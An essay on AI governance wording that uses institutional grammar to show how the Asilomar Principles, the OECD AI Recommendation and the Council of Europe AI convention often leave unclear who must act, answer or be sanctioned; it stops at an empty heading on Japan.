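# Who Must Act When AI Safety Principles Name No Responsible Party

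## How to read a principle for who must act

AI safety principles are general statements of what people should achieve or respect when they build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, international bodies and campaign groups have published many of them. The organisation AlgorithmWatch had listed 173 sets of AI ethics guidelines by January 2024, according to *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025), which compares AI principles with earlier attempts to write bills of rights for the internet. Drafters often describe a result, such as safe or fair AI, without saying who must bring it about. Company pledges and laws on AI differ greatly in how fully they specify who must act.

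Almost nobody would object to this invented principle: "AI systems should be tested before release." Suppose a company that has built a chatbot for hospitals agrees with it, but assumes that each hospital will do the testing, since only the hospital knows its patients. A software firm that builds the chatbot into a booking service assumes that the company has already tested it. The health regulator is waiting for the legislature to give it the power to ask for test results. The hospital manager who buys the booking service assumes that somebody tested it because it is on sale. All four sincerely agree with the principle, but nobody has tested anything, and an injured patient could not point to any one of them as the party that failed.

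Part of the trouble is grammatical, since a passive verb lets a writer state an obligation without naming who must act. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, gives the example "Responsible AI should be implemented". Poudyal reviewed 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in universities. "Responsible AI" or "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times in 59 of them, "institutional responsibility" twice and "human responsibility" once. These counts from academic abstracts are weak evidence of how often policy drafters do the same, but the invented sentence uses the same construction.

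### Duties, answers and blame

A principle states a goal or value, usually without specifying how to reach it or who should try. A rule specifies an act, the circumstances that call for it and, normally, who must perform it. The addressee of a text is the party its drafters direct it to. The duty-bearer is the person, organisation or state that must do what the text calls for. The addressee and duty-bearer are often the same, but an open letter to "the AI community" has an addressee even though nobody could list its duty-bearers.

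"Responsible" is ambiguous because it can refer to the future or the past. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to do something, such as the maker's duty to test the chatbot before launch. Liability concerns what has already happened. For example, a court may have to decide who pays after the chatbot has given a patient the wrong dose. A company can be liable for a harm even if it had no specific duty to test, and it can neglect a duty to test without harming anyone.

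A third concept, accountability, is the obligation to answer to somebody for what one did or failed to do. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of British and EU documents on AI in public services, treats it as the question of who answers for AI, and to whom. It separates this from who decides to use a system, who builds and runs it, and how the various bodies work together. It is easy to forget to ask to whom someone is accountable. A testing team that reports only to its own chief executive is accountable, but in a way that doesn't help the patient.

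Most arguments about who should act concern four kinds of party. A developer is an organisation that builds an AI model or system. EU law has a separate term, "provider", for the party that puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that puts a system to use in its own work or in a service for others, as the hospital does. A user is a person or organisation that uses a system without substantially changing it, such as the patient who types a question into the chatbot. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, a firm that builds a model and runs its own customer service on it is both developer and deployer.

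The state is the remaining party, and the least unified. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists 144 governance bodies. Governments created 31 of them for AI, another 84 are older bodies that have since acquired a formal AI mandate, and 29 have functions that reach AI without a formal mandate. The study also found that the power to compel and the mandate to address AI sit in different institutions, so a body responsible for AI may be unable to compel anyone to act. A principle that begins "States should ensure" therefore has an addressee but leaves open which office must act.

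### Principles and rights

A statement is a principle partly because it doesn't specify who must act. Yilma reports legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that principles "leave their subjects unspecified" and so prescribe very unspecific actions. Yilma contrasts them with rights, which on Raz's account are grounds of duties, so most rights have duty-bearers who must satisfy the interest that the right protects. For example, a patient's right to know that software read her scan would require somebody to tell her, while a principle of transparency alone would not require anyone in particular to do so.

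Raz's own account of rights makes the contrast less sharp than that. One can know that a right exists, Raz argues in *The Nature of Rights*, without knowing who owes the duties that follow from it. The example is a child's right to education. Anyone who accepts the right knows that there are duties to provide schooling. It takes further argument, from what Raz calls principles of responsibility, to settle whether the parents owe it first and the community steps in if they fail, or whether the community owes it from the start, and then whether "community" means the town or the nation. Turning an AI principle into a right therefore does not produce a name. It does produce a person with a claim, and that person's interest is a reason to go and find the name. (Whether a principle that assigns nothing can oblige someone all the same is a harder question, and easier to judge with real texts in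 view.)

### The institutional grammar

Lawyers and political scientists need a way to see exactly what a sentence lacks. In 1995 two political scientists, Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, proposed one, which now goes by the name of institutional grammar. It splits a statement about how people should behave into five parts:

- **Attributes:** who has to act, whether one organisation or everyone of a certain kind.
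- **Deontic:** the word that makes the act a duty, a permission or a prohibition (must, may, must not).
- **Aim:** the act itself.
- **Conditions:** when, where and how the statement applies.
- **Or else:** the sanction, meaning the stated consequence of not complying.

Crawford and Ostrom sort statements by which of five parts they contain: who acts, a deontic such as "must", the action, the conditions, and the sanction. "Drivers must halt at a red light, or else the police will fine them" has all five, so it is a rule. A statement without the sanction is a norm, and one with neither sanction nor deontic is a shared strategy, such as a habit among local drivers of letting one car in at a junction. In everyday use, "rule" also covers specific duties with no penalty attached. That broader sense is more convenient for AI documents, where penalties are often missing.

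Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues were the first to apply the grammar to legislation, using two American laws. Researchers have since applied it to other texts, including a UNESCO convention and, in *Governance in Practice* (2026), the governance documents of open-source software projects. Frantz and Siddiki (2020) revised the grammar in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* and added a slot for the person or thing that receives the action. In their version, a statement about conduct is complete only if it has an actor, an act and a context, while the deontic and the sanction are optional. A coder may infer the actor from the surrounding text if the drafters left it out.

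That allowance matters a good deal for AI principles, and the UNESCO work shows how far it extends. *Entity Graph Extraction from Legal Acts* (2022) describes an attempt to apply the grammar to the 2003 Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage. The grammar accepts duties only in the active voice, so the researchers had to find an actor for every passive. This was easy when the sentence named one, as in "The Committee shall be assisted by the UNESCO Secretariat". Elsewhere the drafters wrote that a report "shall be brought to the attention of the General Conference of UNESCO" without saying by whom. The preceding sentences mentioned two candidates, the Committee and the General Assembly, but experts on the convention knew that the job falls to the Secretariat.

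Computer programs have the same difficulty. *Computational Identification of Regulatory Statements in EU Legislation* (2025) describes a program that classifies a sentence as regulatory only if it finds the regulated party. Unusual phrasing caused most of its misses, and in many of them the program had failed to find that party.

Readers can sometimes infer who must act from a passive sentence. The UNESCO experts could do this because the convention has a small, fixed set of bodies with known jobs, and they had only to pick one. There is no such set for "AI systems should be tested before release", so a reader can guess that the developer must do the testing while the developer guesses that someone else must.

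### Filling in the parts

In the invented sentence, "tested" is an aim, though a vague one, and "before release" is a condition. "Should" is a weak deontic, closer to advice than to an order. The sentence has no sanction and no actor, and the actor is the first thing to look for.

> The developer of an AI system should test it before release.

The patient, or a journalist, now knows where to send a complaint, and the hospital's purchasing manager knows whom to ask for the results. The developer can still reply that it considered the advice carefully and decided against it. A stronger verb removes that reply:

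> The developer of an AI system must test it before release.

A developer that skips the tests has now breached a duty, whatever it thinks of their value. But the conditions still need work, because "release" could mean a public launch, a trial with ten hospitals or the day the company's own staff start using the system, and a developer in a hurry will choose whichever comes last.

> The developer of an AI system must test it at least 30 days before first offering it to anyone outside the company.

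With this version, an outsider can date a failure. If the first hospital gets access on 1 July and no test has taken place by 1 June, the developer was late on 1 June. The outsider still can't prove much, because an engineer who spends an afternoon typing questions into the chatbot has, in some sense, tested it. The principle therefore needs a more specific aim.

> The developer of an AI system must run the regulator's published safety tests on it, and publish the results, at least 30 days before first offering it to anyone outside the company.

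Anyone can now check whether the results are on the developer's website, and a missing page is evidence of a breach. But the more exactly drafters specify the act, the sooner it goes out of date. A set of tests for this year's chatbots may miss what next year's can do. That is a fair reason to leave the aim loose in a document that has to last, but a much weaker reason to leave out the actor, since the term "the developer" will not go out of date nearly as fast.

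The last addition is the sanction:

> The developer of an AI system must run the regulator's published safety tests on it and publish the results at least 30 days before first offering it to anyone outside the company. If the developer fails to do so, the regulator must fine the developer one per cent of its annual turnover.

Someone can now impose a penalty. The guide to *IG Parser* (2025), a program for coding texts with the grammar, treats an "or else" as a separate statement with the same components as the first. In the example, the regulator is the actor, "must" is the deontic, and fining is the act. Had the drafters ended with "or else a fine will be imposed", the sanction itself would have lacked an actor. Had they written "may fine", the regulator could choose not to. Even with "must", the sentence has no "or else" for a regulator that fails to act. Drafters could keep adding clauses,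 but at some point the sanctions run out and only courts, elections and newspapers remain.

Even the full version has a gap that its grammar will not reveal, because none of the five parts identifies to whom the actor must answer. Poudyal includes this in a list of what a real responsibility relationship contains: a bearer, an action, a standard, a consequence, and an audience with a claim to an explanation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this point, with four questions for any AI governance text: who is affected, what harm someone is tracking, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the harm. It argues that a duty on a public agency is different from a right that the affected person can invoke.

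Their main case is North Carolina, whose Responsible Use Framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect. The framework names both the actor and the act, but it disclaims any enforceable right, so a resident who never received a notice can't use it to enforce the duty. Gaikwad and colleagues add that a government often puts a duty in one document and its enforcement in another, such as a later statute, a budget line or a contract clause, and that the second document may not exist yet. A reader therefore has to look for a sanction elsewhere before deciding that a text has none.

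### Three defects that look alike

Critics of AI principles tend to call them all toothless or vague. Those complaints run together three faults that need different repairs.

A text may have no addressee, like the invented sentence in its first form. Naming who must act would fix this, but adding a penalty would not. "AI systems should be tested before release, on pain of a fine of one million dollars" is stricter, but nobody knows whom to fine because it still doesn't identify who must do the testing.

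A text may instead address a group too broad to single anyone out, as in "All stakeholders must ensure that AI systems are tested." Each party then waits for another to act, as in the hospital story, because the stakeholders share one task that nobody has divided among them. A large group can still have clear duties if each member has a separate one. There are many millions of drivers, yet every driver at a red light knows what to do, because each has their own brake pedal and their own duty to stop. "Every developer must test its own systems" works in the same way. Drafters can fix the stakeholder principle by dividing the task.

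A text may also have a clear addressee but no sanction, like the fourth rewriting above, which names the developer, the tests and the deadline but no consequence. This is a much smaller fault than the others. An outsider can still complain to the right party, date the failure and prove it, and that may be enough for a company that cares about its reputation. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008), a critique of Crawford and Ostrom, argues that some "or else" can always be assumed outside routine behaviour, which blurs their line between norms and rules. A developer that breaks a public promise may well lose customers, but no one has undertaken to make that happen, and the size of the loss depends on who is paying attention at the time. It seems better to keep "sanction" for consequences that someone has stated in advance, and to count bad publicity separately.

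One document can have all of these faults in different places, so a reader has to go through it sentence by sentence, or in smaller units. The coders of the UNESCO convention split one sentence about selecting and promoting heritage programmes, projects and activities into 18 statements. AI documents are seldom that dense, and the same five parts are enough to analyse every case that follows, whether conference delegates, company lawyers or legislators drafted it.

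## The Asilomar Principles of 2017 and how typical they are

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements on how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. They came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, held at Asilomar in California on 5–8 January 2017. According to the Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, more than 100 people attended, from fields such as economics, law, ethics and philosophy.

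The organisers and attendees of the Asilomar conference wrote the principles together. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers read earlier reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps to turn into principles. They surveyed the attendees before the conference and revised the draft heavily. At Asilomar, small groups went through the draft, added new principles and in several cases left rival versions of the same principle. The institute then asked all the attendees which versions they supported, and at least 90 per cent of them supported each of the final 23 principles.

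FLI published the result as an open letter, which 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people have signed, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Signing expresses support but commits the signatory to nothing in particular, and a chief executive who signs does not bind the company. In 2023 a member of California's Assembly introduced a resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), to endorse the list as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and policies, lists the resolution as enacted. A legislature can assign duties by statute, but this resolution endorsed the principles without naming anyone who must carry them out.

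### What the sentences are about

The simplest test of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is to take the grammatical subject of each one.

| Subject | Principles | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People in a particular role | Race Avoidance ("teams developing AI systems"); Responsibility ("designers and builders") | 2 |
| People in general | Personal Privacy ("people"); Human Control ("humans"); Capability Caution ("we") | 3 |
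| The technology | Safety, Value Alignment, Human Values and Recursive Self-Improvement (all "AI systems"); Shared Benefit ("AI technologies"); Importance ("advanced AI"); Common Good ("superintelligence") | 7 |
| Something else, such as "risks", "investments", "an arms race" or an impersonal "it" | Research Goal, Research Funding, Science-Policy Link, Research Culture, Failure Transparency, Judicial Transparency, Liberty and Privacy, Shared Prosperity, Non-subversion, AI Arms Race, Risks | 11 |

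A broader count would add three principles that mention a role later in the sentence, such as Research Culture, which concerns trust "among researchers and developers of AI". Most of the principles would still not name anyone responsible for acting.

The choice of verbs makes the problem worse, because the strongest one, "must", is never applied to a person or organization. It appears in only three principles, where its subjects are the application of AI to personal data, risks, and self-improving AI systems. The principle about teams developing AI uses "should". Designers and builders are described only as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of their systems, with "a responsibility and opportunity" to shape those implications. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the outcome, which would include the hospital patient, and people are free to pass up an opportunity.

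The principles about people in general do little to identify who must act. Personal Privacy gives people a right to access and control their data, which identifies a claimant in Raz's sense but not who owes her a duty. Human Control says "humans" should choose whether to delegate decisions to AI, without specifying which humans. For a loan decision, that could mean the bank manager or the applicant, though only the manager is likely to get the choice.

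### Four principles in detail

The safety principle begins, "AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". A reader looking for a responsible person would probably try the developer first, but the developer doesn't control a system for its whole lifetime. A hospital might run a chatbot for eight years, connected to a records system that the developer has never seen. The developer controls how the chatbot behaves at launch, but the hospital controls much of what happens to it later. The principle could have assigned duties to each of them separately. It adds that systems should be "verifiably" safe "where applicable and feasible", but doesn't specify who does the checking or who decides whether checking is feasible. If the developer decides, it may have a financial incentive to call expensive tests infeasible.

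Race Avoidance is much better specified: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It has an actor, an act and a purpose. But it is hard to show that any one team has broken it, because cooperation takes at least two. Suppose one team offers to delay its launch until both it and a rival have finished testing, and the rival declines. The rival can say that the terms were bad, and the first team can then launch early too because it had nobody to cooperate with. This is the same problem as a shared task that nobody has divided, but in a smaller group. A rule such as "Every team must finish the agreed safety tests before launch, whatever its rivals do" would divide the task, and each team could keep or break the rule on its own. "Teams" is also an odd word to use, since the executives who set a launch date may not belong to the team that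 has to meet it.

Under the principle on risks, catastrophic risks and existential ones (threats to humanity's survival) "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people and has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the expected toll is eight million deaths. At one in a million, it is eight thousand. The required effort therefore differs a thousandfold between these two estimates, and informed people disagree by at least that much. If the principle named developers or governments as the ones who must plan, readers would at least know whose estimate to dispute. Because it refers only to "planning" and "efforts" without naming who must undertake them, a company that considers the danger remote can meet the standard,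 by its own estimate, with a very small budget.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a better version of itself, which is then better at producing the next. The Asilomar Principles state that systems designed to do this, or to copy themselves, in ways that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". "Subject to" suggests that an outside party, such as a regulator, imposes the measures, but it could equally describe a developer's own precautions. A developer who reads the sentence as a request for legislation and a legislator who reads it as a description of good laboratory practice can therefore each expect the other to act.

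The word "designed" leaves another gap. If engineers use a model to write most of the code for its successor, they can truthfully say that nobody designed the model to improve itself. Naming an actor would help here. A rule beginning "A developer that uses an AI system to build a more capable one must…" would apply based on what the developer does, which is easier to establish than a system's purpose.

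Some signatories supplied a missing subject when FLI asked them for comments. One principle says, in the passive, that AI systems should be designed to align with human values. Commenting on it, Anca Dragan, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, said that "we" must tell machines to optimise for the world we want. On the principle that advanced AI "should be planned for", Kay Firth-Butterfield, an adjunct professor of law, said that "we" need to plan, and blamed "our civil systems" for how badly people do it. Dragan seems to mean whoever sets a machine's objective, while Firth-Butterfield seems to mean society and its institutions.

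### Other guidelines of the time

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of AI principles and guidelines, including Asilomar's. They searched until April 2019 and coded the texts by hand. Asilomar was one of only 13 documents that didn't specify a target audience. Another 27 addressed several groups, 24 addressed the issuing organisation's own members or staff, and the remaining 20 addressed a narrower audience, such as the public sector or developers.

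Naming an audience does not assign it duties, and the other documents were little better at saying who bears them. Sixty referred to responsibility or accountability, but Jobin and colleagues found that the terms were "rarely defined". Depending on the document, the responsible party was the developer, the designer, "institutions" or "industry". The drafters also disagreed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is. Some sensibly recommended clarifying who is responsible and legally liable, if possible in advance, but someone must also carry out that recommendation. Jobin and colleagues counted documents and themes, so their study has no figure comparable to Asilomar's two in 23, but it does show that the confusion was general at the time, at least in the five European languages they could read.

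Medicine shows that principles can work without naming an actor. Medical ethicists commonly use four: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

- **A common aim.** Doctors have a fiduciary duty to their patients, meaning a duty to put the patient's interests first. Companies that develop AI, and their employees, owe that kind of duty mainly to shareholders.
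- **A professional history.** The American Medical Association first published its code in 1847, and doctors have since revised their standards after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable account of what a good developer does.
- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies turn general principles into day-to-day requirements.
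- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice claim or lose the licence to practise. The main professional bodies in computing can do little more than expel a member, who can carry on working.

These arrangements identify who must act when a principle doesn't say. "Respect the patient's autonomy" applies to a particular doctor because she has a licence, a patient and a board that can end her career. The experts on the UNESCO convention could name the Secretariat for a similar reason. AI principles that name no one have no such arrangements behind them.

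Mittelstadt's evidence also suggests that better wording is not enough. A 2018 study found that the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, although the code is explicitly for computing professionals. A review of research on unethical behaviour at work found that merely having a code had no discernible effect. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. Mittelstadt therefore proposes licensing developers of high-risk AI, and wants AI ethics to cover companies as well as individual professionals. Some of the argument is dated, because there was no general law on AI in 2019 and there are now several. But the comparison with medicine still explains why the drafters of AI principles could not expect to get the same results by copying its wording.

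### Documents in 2026

Governments have written many laws and guidance documents on AI, so a fair picture of the present has to include them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project, has used a language model to classify more than 1,000 documents from the AGORA archive as it stood on 23 March 2026. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. They chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the full task.

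The model scores each document from 1 to 3 on each topic. For risks, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) defines a 1 as no mention of the risk, a 2 as a brief mention without specific measures, and a 3 as a description of measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* also sorts the parties into those who propose a document, the "targets" who must comply with it, those who enforce it and those who monitor how well it works. These categories are close to the questions of who must act and who can check.

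The MIT AI Risk Initiative reported in an earlier version of the map that developers and deployers receive nearly equal attention as targets, and inferred that governments regard the two as about equally responsible. The result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A law that gives separate duties to the developer and to the hospital deploying the system would produce equal attention, but so would a law that tells "developers and deployers" to make AI safe without saying which of them must do what. The researchers also warn that the model tends to find coverage where a document only uses governance terms. Most of the documents are American and came from government, so comparing them with the 84 guidelines of 2019 would show the difference between laws and ethics codes at least as much as any change over time.

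The scores for risks are more informative, though indirectly. Hung and colleagues analysed 684 federal documents and 24 kinds of risk. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it scored a 3. The rest contain no specific measure against that risk, so they cannot put anyone in charge of one. The sample includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws, such as those on negligence, that apply to AI without mentioning it, so there could be fewer or more actual duties than the scores suggest.

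The same initiative asked 272 experts who should act. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*, they assigned the main responsibility for reducing risks to developers, regulators and standards bodies, and thought the general public was most likely to suffer if those parties failed. That list leaves out deployers, although the official documents give them as much attention as developers.

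The most recent international comparison is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation. It assesses how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of the most capable AI, using 22 indicators in six areas and public information up to 31 August. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation and worse on testing, compliance and accountability. On some indicators, including arrangements for reporting incidents, fewer than 30 per cent of countries (at most seven) had anything relatively stable in place. A stable reporting system needs someone whose job is to report incidents and someone to receive the reports, so at least 17 of the 24 countries have probably yet to settle one or both.

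The World Internet Conference also recommends dividing the work according to how much each party actually controls a model and its uses, what it knows, and how well it can respond. That would be a real advance on Asilomar, because it gives the hospital and the developer something to measure. But the next sentence of the summary calls on governments, businesses, research institutions, international organisations and the public to "draw on their respective strengths", without saying who should do what.

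### The case for leaving the actor out

A respectable reason for leaving the responsible party unnamed is that it can make agreement easier. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreements" in the 1990s for cases in which people agree on something without agreeing on the reasons for it, or on everything that follows from it. If the drafters at Asilomar had insisted on settling who must pay for safety tests, they might not have agreed on any principles.

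The Capability Caution principle reads, in part, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said he agreed with it but was bothered by its apparent hint that superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from nearer problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supported it because he thought researchers should assume that AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. More precise wording that satisfied one of them would probably have lost the other's support.

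The voting rule also made it harder for a principle to name a responsible party. If 100 people vote and 90 per cent must agree, eleven objectors can block a principle. The participants included industry leaders, who could expect to carry many of the duties. It is unclear from FLI's account whether any of the rejected versions named a company's obligations, but one that did would have needed support from nearly everyone, including most of those it named.

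Sunstein's idea fits Asilomar less well than it first appears. He was most interested in people who agree on a particular outcome but disagree about theory, like judges who reach the same verdict for different reasons. The Asilomar participants agreed on abstractions and left the particulars open. Sunstein recognised that constitutions often work like this, but courts fill in a constitution's particulars case by case, and nobody does that for the Asilomar Principles. Mittelstadt adds that vague terms can hide real disagreement, and that companies' declarations of principle give policymakers a reason not to regulate, so open wording may do harm even if it has no other effect.

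Another defence is that general wording lasts longer but, as with the invented testing rule, this is a better reason to be vague about the act than about the actor. The two principles that name a role support this, since "teams developing AI systems" and "designers and builders" are as easy to identify now as in 2017. The phrase "designed to recursively self-improve", which describes a kind of system, has aged badly.

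It is hard to fault the signatories under the principles for what they did later, which is a weakness of the principles. Musk, for example, signed them and founded an AI company, xAI, in 2023. One could argue that another competitor makes the race worse, or that a founder who cares about safety makes it better, and the Race Avoidance principle doesn't settle which is right. If the agreement was meant as a first step, somebody should have gone on to divide up the work, but the text sets no procedure or deadline for doing so.

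FLI has since become more specific about who should act. In its open letter of March 2023, it called on "all AI labs" to pause some of their work for at least six months. In February 2026 FLI's Max Tegmark said that lawmakers must write limits on AI into law, so that people's safety doesn't depend on a company's internal policy. The change is clearest on weapons, where the 2017 principle reads "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." In September 2026, at a forum that FLI co-sponsored, ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a legally binding instrument at a conference in November. A state that refused to negotiate could still endorse the 2017 principle in full, but it would have ignored the 2026 call.

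## The OECD Principles and the Council of Europe convention: "AI actors" and states

The best-known AI principles agreed between governments come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries that works on economic policy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It contains five principles for everyone involved with AI and five recommendations for governments. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024. Any country that adheres to the Recommendation, whether or not it is an OECD member, makes a political commitment to do its best to follow it, but is not legally bound to do so.

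### Who counts as an AI actor

"AI actors" are the subject of three of the OECD's five principles, those on human rights and democratic values, transparency, and accountability. The OECD defines AI actors as people and organisations with "an active role in the AI system lifecycle", including those that deploy or operate AI. The lifecycle runs from planning and data collection through model building, testing and operation to retirement, so a firm that cleans training data and a hospital that runs a chatbot are both AI actors. The principle on inclusive growth has "stakeholders" as its subject, a wider term that also covers anyone AI systems affect.

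The accountability principle is the most specific about AI actors' duties. They should answer for whether AI systems work properly and for respecting the other principles. They should keep data and decisions traceable, so that someone can later work out why a system produced a result. They should also manage risks at every phase of the lifecycle, based on "their roles, the context, and their ability to act".

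The safety principle is the exception because it names no actor. It begins "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe", much like Asilomar's. In 2024 the OECD added that "mechanisms should be in place" for people to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, but did not specify who must put them there. The same revision moved the passages on traceability and risk management, which named AI actors, from the safety principle to the accountability principle.

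A reader can still infer who should act, because the OECD calls on all AI actors to implement all five principles "according to their respective roles". Frantz and Siddiki allow coders to make this kind of inference. But it identifies only AI actors as a whole, a category that includes nearly everyone who has worked on the system.

### A fault in a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank has a chatbot on its website. A software company built it on a language model from another firm, the developer. The chatbot starts telling customers that they can withdraw money from a fixed-term savings account at no cost, when they would lose 90 days' interest.

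All three organisations are AI actors, since the developer built the model, the software company adapted it and the bank operates the result. Each also has some ability to act. The bank can take the chatbot off its website immediately, but it can't change the model. The software company can rewrite the instructions the model receives with each question, though it may not know the bank's current terms. The developer can retrain the model, but it doesn't see the customers' conversations or know about the account.

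Under the Recommendation, all three should be accountable according to their roles, but a customer who has lost 90 days' interest can't learn from it which of them must repair the chatbot, or by when. The transparency principle calls for AI actors to give people the information they need to challenge a harmful output, but she doesn't know which of the three must give it to her.

The OECD asks AI actors to co-operate on risks with each other and with "suppliers of AI knowledge and AI resources". Its definition of AI knowledge includes models, so a developer could claim to be a supplier instead of an AI actor. That argument would be weak, because the Recommendation lists building a model as a phase of the lifecycle, but it makes nobody responsible for rejecting the claim.

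### What the OECD asks of governments

The recommendations to governments are clearer about who must act. Governments should invest in research, support the data and computing that AI needs, shape policy and regulation, prepare workers for change, and co-operate internationally. The wording is mild. For example, governments "should consider" public investment and should adapt their regulations "as appropriate". The five recommendations do not include deciding which AI actor must do what. A government could decide this as a way to implement the principles, but if it never did, it would not be ignoring any particular recommendation.

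The Digital Policy Committee reports to the OECD's Council on how countries are implementing the Recommendation and whether it is still relevant. Its 2024 report concluded that countries were implementing the Recommendation and found it a useful reference, but that parts needed updating. The next report is due by May 2029, within five years of the revision, and later ones at least every ten years, which is slow for AI. The reviews cover the Recommendation as a whole, so neither the bank nor the developer has to answer to the committee.

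### A treaty addressed to states

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, put the duties on states instead. Nearly every duty in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, begins "Each Party shall" (Council of Europe, 2024). A party is a state, or the EU, that has agreed to be bound. In terms of the institutional grammar, the actor is clear and the deontic, "shall", is strong.

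The convention is much looser about what states must do. Article 9, for example, requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in its explanatory report that "measures" can include existing laws, non-binding guidance and industry agreements, so a state whose laws are already good enough can comply without doing anything new.

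But Article 9 addresses the problem that the bank's customer faces. According to the explanatory report, it reflects a need for "clear lines of responsibility" and for a way to trace decisions back to specific people or organisations. The report suggests, among other measures, placing specific obligations on those who operate AI systems. A state that joins the treaty therefore becomes responsible for making sure that somebody is answerable, a job the OECD gives to no one in particular.

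Testing works in a similar way. Under Article 16, a party's measures must "require, where appropriate, testing" before anyone makes a system available for first use, and again after significant changes. This is close to the invented principle "AI systems should be tested before release", and it still doesn't specify who does the testing. However, a government must now name a tester or defend its view that testing isn't appropriate. Under the same article, each party must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, but the decision is its own.

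### Private companies under the treaty

Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. If the software company ran a chatbot for the tax office, the convention's duties would cover that work. For other private activity, including the bank's, a party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It must declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

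The second option could be very weak. According to the explanatory report, the duty is binding but doesn't require new legislation, and voluntary measures may be enough. A government could perhaps comply by encouraging banks to adopt a code of conduct. If that code said only that "chatbots should be accurate", the customer would be no better off. The drafters expected states that chose this option to develop their approach over time, but set no deadline.

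Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the treaty's obligations to private companies. The EU will do so through its AI Act, which gives separate duties to providers and deployers. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but hasn't specified them in its declaration, so people there have less idea what to expect from the treaty than people in Norway.

Stoyanova argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the setting in which states negotiated the treaty affected how it covers public authorities and private companies. Those states included the United States, Canada and Japan as well as European countries. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors".

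### Exemptions, monitoring and entry into force

The treaty exempts some activities whoever carries them out. It excludes national defence entirely, and a party needn't apply it to activities that protect its national security, although other international law still covers both. Research and development is also exempt while a system is not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, however, once a developer releases a system, its design and development should in principle comply too, so the developer can't excuse a bad design because it dates from the research stage.

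Each party must set up or designate its own body to oversee compliance, and ensure that it is independent and has the powers and resources it needs. Internationally, the Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states themselves, monitors compliance. Each party must report to the conference on what it has done about public and private uses of AI, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone. States that disagree about the treaty must resolve the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

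The treaty requires each party to let affected people complain to its own authorities, but individuals can't complain to the Conference of the Parties. People in Council of Europe countries can also bring a human rights case against their state in the European Court of Human Rights, but under a much older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights.

None of these mechanisms is operating yet. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. A signatory is not bound until it ratifies, and only the EU had done so, having ratified on 15 May 2026.

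The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four must come from the 15 signatories that are member states. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts at the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would bind nobody before 1 April 2027.

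### Japan's division of roles

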